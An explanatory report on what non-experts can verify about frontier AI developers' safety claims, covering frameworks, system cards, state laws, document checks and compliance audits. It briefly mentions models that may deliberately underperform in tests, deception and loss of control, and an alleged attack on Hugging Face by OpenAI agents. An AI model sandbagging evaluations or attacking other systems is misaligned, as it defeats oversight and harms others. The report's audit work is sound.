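# What non-experts can verify about the safety claims of frontier AI developers

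## Safety claims and the non-experts asked to check them

Companies that build advanced AI models publish claims about the safety of those models: what the models can do, how staff tested them, which safeguards surround them and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Most of the people who have to decide whether to rely on these claims have never trained a model and will never see inside one. More of them will soon face that decision. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on AI safety that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the signers agreed on in December. Each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aims to convene an independent board committee to review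 compliance by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and often base it on computing power. California's law on such models, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses performance, and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best.

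An evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. It may be a set of scored exam questions, an attempt by hired attackers to get past the safeguards, or a trial in which novices try a task with and without the model's help. A weak test can miss an ability the model has, so evaluators also try to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, added tools or further training, which is called elicitation.

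A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Its core is a conditional promise. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches a "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

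A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. Because the framework normally exists before the model does, a reader can compare what the developer promised in the framework with what it later reported in the card. California now requires large developers to publish the main contents of both.

### Who does the checking

The people who check or pass on these claims come from ordinary professions, and each has a decision to make.

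| Who | What they must decide | What they normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant or compliance auditor | Whether to sign an opinion that the company did what a law or its own policy requires | Records and staff that the company makes available under contract |
| Insurer | Whether to cover AI-related losses, at what price and with which exclusions | Answers to questionnaires, published documents, past losses |
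| Procurement officer | Whether to buy, and on what terms | Published documents, the seller's replies and certificates, the product on trial |
| Board member | Whether to accept management's case for a release | Papers that management prepares, and more on request |
| Official in an attorney general's office | Whether to investigate or sue | Published documents, complaints, employees' reports; internal records once the office can compel them |
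| Journalist | Whether a story stands up | Published documents, the public product, sources inside the company |
| Campaign group | Whether to endorse, criticise or press for a change | Published documents and the public product |

How much proof people need depends on the decision they are making. An insurer can accept some uncertainty and charge for it, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because nobody has characterised the risks well enough to price them. A procurement officer mostly needs to compare one seller with another, and a journalist may need only one documented discrepancy. The official has a harder task, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Proving that a statement was wrong is therefore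 not enough.

Some of these people cannot even see the standard they would check a developer against. On 9 September 2026, a group of advocates wrote to President Trump asking for publication of the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without seeing the framework, they could not tell whether any company had met its terms.

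### Access and expertise

Non-experts trying to check a company's safety claims lack access to the model and the company's records, and they also lack the training needed to interpret them. These are separate problems, though people often treat them as one.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to use either. Black-box access means sending the model queries and reading its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model. Information includes the training data, internal test results and the design of the safeguards. Time can be very short. Apollo Research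 and the UK AI Security Institute, two specialist evaluators, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, so these two were still better placed than most.

An outside machine-learning researcher may know which experiment would settle a question but have no way to run it. Even well-established evaluators depend on the companies for access. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it model access and tokens, the units developers use to measure usage. A board member of one of those companies, by contrast, can ask for any of its test reports but may not be able to tell a rigorous test from a weak one.

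Expertise also comes in more than one kind. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a firm that sells AI assurance, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and methods of attack, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. An auditor with twenty years' experience of finding backdated approvals, for example, has a skill that many machine-learning researchers lack.

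A contract, a statute or a subpoena can supply access, but expertise has to come from hiring or training, and it is scarce. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that few people combine technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies under audit often lure those people away. A procurement officer without such expertise would be no better able to judge a model after receiving its complete weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

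### Five types of claim

How much either shortage matters depends on what the developer has claimed. A system card mixes very different kinds of statements, sometimes within a paragraph. Suppose a developer releases a model named Tern whose system card includes the following five sentences.

"We published version 3 of our safety framework on 2 March, and it sets a threshold for biological weapons" is a publication claim. It is true if the document exists, appeared on that date and contains the threshold. Most of the evidence is in the document itself, and an archived copy of the web page can help with the date, so anyone who can read carefully can check the claim without access to the developer's internal information.

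A developer might claim, "Our safety committee reviewed all test results before it approved the release." This is a procedure claim, and it is true if the step took place as described, in the order described. The evidence is inside the company, in minutes, approvals, timestamped test logs and the recollections of people who were present. Reading it takes more patience than knowledge of machine learning. The word "all" is hard to verify because the checker has to establish which tests staff ran, including any whose results never reached the committee. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as a central difficulty of rigorous audits.

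A developer that says "Tern answered 41 of 100 questions correctly on our virology test" is making a result claim. The claim is true if Tern got that score on that test under the stated conditions. A checker can compare the claim with the raw answers and the marking scheme, but an independent rerun would be better evidence. The checker also needs to know which version of Tern took the test, how many attempts it had at each question and whether safeguards were blocking some of the answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, public documents rarely give such conditions in full.

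The capability claim "Tern cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon" covers far more than the virology test does. It applies to every prompt, every added tool and every determined user, including ones the developer never thought of. A behaviour claim, such as "Tern does not deceive its users", is equally broad. Test scores are relevant to the capability claim only with a further argument connecting exam marks to success in a laboratory. Trials with real novices are more directly relevant, as are evidence of serious elicitation and the record of use after release.

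"With these safeguards in place, the risk of releasing Tern is acceptable" is a sufficiency claim. It depends partly on facts about what the model can do, how well the safeguards hold and how many people will try to defeat them. It also depends on a standard for how much risk the public should bear, and for whose benefit. Supporting the claim requires all the evidence above, an argument that connects that evidence, and an explicit statement of the standard. Experiments can't determine the standard, and a machine-learning specialist has no more authority over it than a legislator or a citizen does.

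The later claims depend partly on the earlier ones, but the earlier ones support them only weakly. The capability claim would lose some support if the score of 41 were false, but Tern may still be dangerous even if the score is exactly right.

### Matching the records and testing the thing itself

Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a statement or product matches its specification or records, from validation, checking that it works for its purpose. Comparing the figure of 41 in Tern's system card with the test log is verification, while asking whether a hundred virology questions show anything about how much the model would help an attacker is validation. (Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for confirming any specific claim.) The distinction also applies to claims about procedure. The minutes may prove that the committee met before the release, but not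 that two hours with a slide deck amounted to a review.

People with ordinary professional training and access to records can do verification. Validation usually requires someone who understands what the test or safeguard is for and how it might fail, though a lay reader can still ask for the reasoning and notice when a company gives none.

Confirming a claim is also often much harder or much easier than refuting it. The claim that Tern cannot help a novice covers every possible attempt, so one good demonstration refutes it, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove it. Testers may miss a dangerous capability that exists, an error Charnock and colleagues call a false negative. A claim that a model *can* do something is easier to confirm than to refute, because one successful run is strong evidence for it, while repeated failure may only reflect poor elicitation.

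Records, too, can refute a claim more conclusively than they can confirm it. Minutes dated the day before Tern's release would support the developer's statement about its committee without proving that anyone read the results, whereas minutes dated the day after would refute it. When a critic disproves one premise behind a sufficiency claim, the company's argument fails. That is a serious finding, but the risk might still be acceptable for some other reason.

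People without a technical background will often find it easier to refute a safety claim than to confirm it, because anyone who reads two documents can see a contradiction between them. A reader who looks for contradictions and finds none has learned a little, but not enough to report the claims as confirmed.

### How much needs a specialist

People who work on this problem disagree about how much non-experts can verify through such reading. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. They expect this need to grow because companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, withhold details that would help attackers, and eventually build models that deliberately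 perform below their ability in tests. Brundage has a stake in this debate because he founded an institute that promotes such audits, though Kahn reports that it does not intend to conduct them itself.

The opposing view is that much of what goes wrong shows up in documents and conduct. *California SB 53* relies heavily on that idea, since it requires developers to publish and makes a misleading publication a violation in itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for outside validation of its risk models based only on the text of its framework, which promised no more than to engage external parties "where appropriate". METR read the twelve published policies and found that only seven addressed eliciting a model's full capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, a TechCrunch journalist could report the absence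 without access to the model's internals. These findings concern only documents, however, and a company with a vague framework may do careful work that it has not described.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) studies how California should carry out its AI safety law. It proposes that companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and that government bodies check their claims. The government would still need people who can do the checking.

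Bringing in specialists does not settle every question either. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the evaluators.

Much of the dispute is about which safety claims fail most often, and how much harm the failures do. Accountants and reporters can catch many of the failures that consist of a missing report or a skipped step, but they will almost never catch a capability that nobody elicited. The public record is a poor guide to which kind is more common, because outsiders mostly hear about the failures they are able to see. A missing report can make the news on the day of release, whereas a capability that every tester missed leaves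 no trace in the documents. A count of past scandals therefore probably overstates the share of failures that a careful reader of documents would catch.

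## Checking whether the documents are complete and consistent

A document check compares what a developer has published with a list of what it ought to have published. The checker marks each item on the list as present or absent, then compares the document with earlier versions and with the company's other statements, and checks its date against the model's release date. Two people who disagree about a result can check it against the same page.

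### The list of required items

A checklist taken from a statute carries more weight than one written by a campaign group, because a missing item may be a breach of the law. California's SB 53 has provided such a list since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the company applies when a model reaches one, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from the company's own use of its models.

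For each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a transparency report, which can form part of a system card. Seven of its eleven required items are simple facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The other four are summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. A report with only the first seven items would be 64% complete but contain nothing about catastrophic risk, so a checker should report the mark for each item as well as any total.

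New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's lists almost word for word, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires an outside audit.

The European Union's list is longer, but outsiders see less of the result. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose another way. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code asks them to publish only summaries, and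 only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. Under the Code's first commitment, a company that builds the model into its own product should also receive relevant documentation, so some procurement officers can ask for it.

| Source of the duty | What the public can read | What goes only to government | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | The framework, and a transparency report no later than the model's release | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | California's attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million per violation |
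| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same documents, with a more detailed framework | The same kinds of report | New York's attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| EU Code, under AI Act rules that apply from August 2025 | Summaries, in some cases | The framework and a Model Report for each model | The European Commission, from August 2026 |

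Neither state lets private parties sue for these penalties. A campaign group that finds a gap can complain to the attorney general or tell a journalist.

### Finding the document and marking the items

Documents can be hard to find even when they exist. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, the researchers searched the web, checked company websites by hand, used an AI search agent and emailed the companies to confirm the set of documents. They acknowledge that they may still have missed some. Anyone who records a document as missing should therefore note where and when they looked. They should also save a dated copy of everything they find, because a developer can edit a web page without notice.

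Some items need a mark other than "present" or "absent". An explained redaction, for example, is different from an omission. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but the developer must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. Vague entries are harder to mark. Suppose the framework for Tern, the invented model from the previous section, includes the sentence "We may consult outside experts when useful." One reader could mark the use of outside assessors as present because the topic appears, and another could mark it as absent because the company has promised nothing. The checker needs to write a rule for such cases before reading.

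In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partially addresses, and up to 100% on others. Vague wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best provision among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. The team disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

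*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on a broader list of 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly, perhaps, because the 2025 index used new indicators and included new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM does not build the most capable models, and its score measures disclosure, so it is of little use for comparing IBM's safety work with anyone else's.

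The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their wider safety practices as well as their documents. The December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade, C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D-minus.

These rankings do not always agree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only commitments in the frameworks, while the other ratings also give credit for research and system cards. They add that Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording. An insurer who wants to know whether a company has promised to monitor its models after release would learn more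 from the company's score on that criterion than from any total score.

Reviews of system cards and similar release reports have found large gaps too. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 of developers' release reports and found that they covered subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact sparsely and often superficially.

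### How far two readers agree

A score depends on the reader as well as on the document. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. That probably improved the scores, but it cannot show how closely two people would have agreed if they had scored the same items without consulting each other.

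The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but it can flatter them. If most items are present, two careless readers who tick "present" nearly every time will agree on most of the list. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for the agreement chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two readers mark 100 items in Tern's documents as follows.

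| | Reader B: present | Reader B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: present | 70 | 10 |
| Reader A: absent | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 items, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each marked 80 items as present and 20 as absent. If they had distributed those marks at random, both would have chosen "present" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "absent" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

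The figure is so low because Reader B agreed about only 10 of the 20 items that Reader A marked as absent, as the table shows. A journalist would report these marks of absence, or an official would act on them, yet half of them depend on who did the reading. The estimate is also rough because it rests on only 100 items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62.

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each mark is. If the readers had agreed on 40 items as present and 40 as absent, and disagreed on the other 20, half in each direction, the agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.60. It is best to publish the whole table along with kappa.

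Evaluators can agree because they all follow the same bad rule, so high agreement doesn't show that a checklist is good. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), three evaluators applied the same guidelines to AI companies' policies on reporting users to the police. The paper warns that their agreement shows only how consistently they applied the guidelines. The results for OpenAI and Microsoft depended on which document the guidelines prioritized when a company had several.

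### Comparing versions and dates

Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A checker can compare the two versions, mark every promise that was weakened or removed, and look for the stated reason. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. In one case, a draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds that the final version, from August 2025, left out. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The comparison does not show why xAI removed the thresholds, since a company may also drop a threshold because it was badly designed.

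Comparing dates is simpler. The transparency report must appear before the model's release or at the same time. Several releases in 2025, before SB 53 applied, would have raised questions under that rule:

- OpenAI told TechCrunch that its April release, GPT-4.1, was not a frontier model and so would not get a system card.
- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card in April. In the meantime it described the release as experimental.
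- xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.
- xAI then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, soon after publishing its August safety policy. Company documents showed that the release broke the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

The replies from OpenAI and Google depended on what counts as "frontier" and "release", and SB 53 now defines both. A company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a release experimental therefore doesn't settle whether the model was deployed. The definition of a frontier model is harder for outsiders to apply, because it depends on how much computing power the company used in training, and companies often keep that figure private. California's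 legislature seems to have noticed this difficulty, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under any new definitions it recommends.

### Comparing the documents with other statements

The last comparison is meant to find contradictions within one document or between a document and the company's other statements. A contradiction is a reason to ask questions, but it may have an innocent explanation. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which looked for conflicts within companies' privacy policies, names the companies but describes its findings as conditions that warrant review, not as allegations of illegality or deceit.

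The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice used comparisons of this kind to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. It made the first allegation in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it was treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour at that level, and the company did not appear to have put them in place.

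OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the system card, under which the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure autonomy. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

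Anyone can check part of this dispute by reading the framework and the card. Under SB 53, OpenAI had to publish a new version of the framework and a justification if the card materially changed the rule, but not if it only explained the old wording. A lawyer could argue either side from the texts. Comparing the documents can't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, because that is a claim about its capabilities.

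The September 2026 allegation rests more directly on missing items. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law. The framework committed the company to assess each new model in four areas of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three in each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the system cards for the next three releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published results for these models, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

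Readers can easily confirm that the tiers are missing from the cards, but there is more than one possible explanation. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and left them out, in which case its published summaries may be incomplete. It may never have assigned them, in which case it may not have followed its own framework, which would be more serious. Or its lawyers may be right that the older assessments meet the legal requirement. Determining which explanation is correct would take internal records and a ruling on what the law requires.

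A developer's statements can also conflict with events. On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state contrasts this with the company's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. Even if the allegations are true, a reader who compared every document OpenAI published before July could have found them all consistent.

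### When the public record contains no response

Outside evaluators often report problems with a model, and a reader can look for signs that the company acted on them. Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

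Casper and colleagues classified 179 of the 211 adverse findings as significant risks under the study's criteria. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of these (86%). They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

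The 86% probably overstates the share of dangers that companies ignored, because the study would not count a fix as a response if the company never announced it or announced it without crediting the evaluator. Private fixes are quite likely, since evaluators often give companies their results before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by outside evaluators working inside a developer, assumes that the evaluators would share their full findings with the company's staff first, and considers publishing nothing as one option. In other cases, the company may have had good reason to think the finding was wrong.

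Readers can't tell from the public record what share of the 179 findings companies acted on, because they don't know how many of those actions companies announced with credit. The study found qualifying responses to 25 findings, or about 14%. If companies announced every action with credit, they acted on 14% of the findings. If they announced a quarter of their actions this way, they acted on 56%, and if they announced only 14%, they acted on all of them.

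Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in a way others can attribute and verify. This is still a serious problem for an insurer, who can't tell a repaired fault from a neglected one and may have to price both the same.

Missing evidence would be more informative if companies had to publish their responses to outside findings. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifically requires developers to disclose these responses. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and finance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one possible form, in which the developer could publish a reply listing the recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each and by when. A reader could then check the list on the due date, and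 an empty entry would count against the company.

### Making the entries specific enough to test

A complete set of documents can still contain false claims. If Tern's card gives a score of 41 but the test log gives 61, someone who checks only that the card includes a score will still mark the result as present. Documents can also be too vague to be proved wrong. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because the companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

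Companies can also tailor their documents to the checklist. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could score well on thresholds while setting them too high to catch anything, or on outside audits while choosing weak auditors. The law may encourage vagueness, because a developer chooses the contents of its own framework and faces penalties for breaking it, so each precise promise adds legal risk. If OpenAI had never promised risk tiers, nobody could have accused it of leaving them out. New York's requirement for detail counters this incentive, but according to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

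Reporting standards are meant to solve this by specifying what each entry must contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under this standard, the developer should explain how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and people each performed on the test, and how the company reached its conclusion from the results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar record of the circumstances of an evaluation, including who carried it out and what access they had.

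Tern's card reports only that the model answered 41 of 100 virology questions correctly. An entry in the spirit of STREAM might add that the testers used the release version with its refusals switched off, that the model averaged 41 over three attempts at each question, and that trained virologists averaged 35. It might also add that the company had decided beforehand to strengthen its safeguards if the model beat the virologists. A reader with no knowledge of virology can see that 41 is more than 35 and look in the same card for the stronger safeguards. If they are missing, the company should explain why. Someone would have to see the company's records to find out whether the testers switched the refusals off.

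## Checking whether the company followed its own procedures

Only internal records could show whether OpenAI's staff had assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards. In a compliance audit, an outside auditor checks whether an organisation did what a law or its own policy requires by reading such records and interviewing the people who made them.

A compliance audit does not establish whether the policy was any good, so a company with an undemanding policy can pass easily. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) treats the policy's quality as a question of adequacy and leaves it to a different kind of review.

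### Following one promise through an audit

OpenAI has promised to give each new model a tier in four areas of risk. An auditor would first restate this promise as something that is either true or false of a given model, such as "Before the release date, staff completed an assessment of this model in each of the four areas, and each assessment ended in a tier." To do this, the auditor has to decide whether an updated version of an old model counts as new, and whether an assessment finished the day after release counts. If the company's procedures name someone who must approve the tiers, the auditor adds that person's approval to the statement.

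Next, the auditor lists the records the work should have left. An assessment should leave test outputs and a written report, and an approval should leave an email or an entry in the software staff use to sign off work. The auditor should write this list before seeing any records, because starting with what the company offers can lead them to treat it as enough. Homewood and colleagues sort the sources into four groups: structural (organisation charts, board minutes), procedural (internal reports, approval emails), operational (staff interviews, observed meetings) and technical (system logs, test results). They warn that structural sources alone give little assurance that anyone complied.

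The auditor then obtains each record from its source. An approval that the auditor watches someone retrieve from the sign-off system is stronger evidence than a copy sent by a company lawyer. If a report mentions an outside evaluator, the auditor can ask the evaluator what it did.

The auditor interviews staff after reading the records, so that the interviews can cover what the records contain. The person who approved the tiers should be able to describe what they read and what would have made them refuse. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish and notes who did each step. But staff may hold back, and Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, worries about confidentiality agreements, and financial rewards that everyone shares if a model ships as reasons. They suggest private interviews and anonymous surveys.

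Where possible, the auditor also repeats a step, for example by recalculating a test score from the raw answers and checking whether the company's rule assigns that score to the recorded tier.

Finally, the auditor reports the exceptions, which are the cases where the evidence does not match the statement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which incident logs did not keep enough of each conversation for investigators, because routine deletion had removed the data before they reached it. The entry for this finding includes a medium risk rating, the consequences, a recommendation to keep flagged sessions for longer (for example, 90 days), and management's response with an owner and a due date.

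| Step | What an accountant can do | Where a specialist is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the promise | Turn it into true-or-false statements | To interpret technical terms |
| Name the records | List approvals, reports and minutes | To explain what traces a test leaves |
| Obtain them | Collect them from the original system, compare dates, write to outsiders | To extract and read some technical logs |
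| Interview | Question approvers and managers | To question engineers about how they ran a test |
| Repeat a step | Recount scores, reapply the rule for tiers | To run the test again |
| Report exceptions | Describe each one and its cause | To judge how dangerous a technical exception is |

An accountant's limits are clearest when the company did everything it promised but chose a poor test. Suppose staff gave a model the lowest tier for loss of control because of its answers to a multiple-choice quiz. An accountant can confirm that the quiz took place, that the score is right and that the tier follows from the score. Judging whether a quiz can reveal a tendency to escape control takes someone who studies such behaviour. Auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operation, and an accountant without technical help can say much more about its operation. Gomez and colleagues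 cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known weaknesses in its software unpatched.

### How many cases the auditor needs

Auditors usually check a sample when there are too many records to read. Suppose that staff fail to follow a procedure in a share p of cases, and the auditor picks n cases at random. The chance that all n turn out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives

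p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a completely clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time.

| Cases checked, with no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten clean cases are limited evidence that staff consistently follow a procedure, because staff who skipped it one time in four would still produce ten clean cases in a row about 6% of the time. Even one exception in 59 cases raises the upper bound on how often staff skip the procedure from 5% to about 8%.

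These figures are a problem for anyone auditing release decisions, because developers make so few of them. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, or roughly three a year. At that rate, a sample of 59 would take nearly 18 years to collect. OpenAI made the three releases without tiers between May and September 2026, but even at that pace, collecting the sample would take more than six years.

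An auditor who examines all three of a year's releases can say whether the company followed its procedure for those three. The bound of 63% applies to the procedure's reliability in general, and so to what can be inferred about a fourth release from three clean cases. Counting the four risk areas separately would give twelve cases and a misleading bound of 22%, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent, and the same people probably did all four assessments of a model under the same deadline.

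A developer may grant staff access to model weights hundreds of times a year, and its monitoring may raise thousands of alerts. Release decisions are much rarer, so it makes sense for an auditor to examine each of them in full and only sample the access grants and alerts.

Sampling from a list of tests cannot reveal a test that staff left off the list. One remedy is to start from a record that the safety team does not control, such as the log of jobs run on the company's computers, and trace each test job to a reported result.

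### Backdated records, vague promises and rewritten frameworks

A manager who forgot to approve a release in July can write the approval in October and date it July. Auditors in every industry look for this, and they rarely need technical knowledge of the product to find it. Sign-off software usually records when an entry was created, even if the person typed a different date. Numbered entries run in sequence, so an approval numbered between two October entries probably dates from October. A document dated July may also mention a result that did not exist then. The best evidence is a copy held outside the company, such as one emailed to an evaluator, because an administrator could alter the company's own system. Homewood and colleagues add that staff who know auditors will read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

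Another problem is that a promise may be too vague to breach. In 2025 Anthropic's framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. If an auditor found that the company had asked nobody, it would still have complied. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewing such commitments could become a box-ticking exercise, and they want reviewers to list the promises that need a clearer definition. They also suggest that companies replace optional clauses with conditional ones, which would require a company to consult an expert if a stated event occurred.

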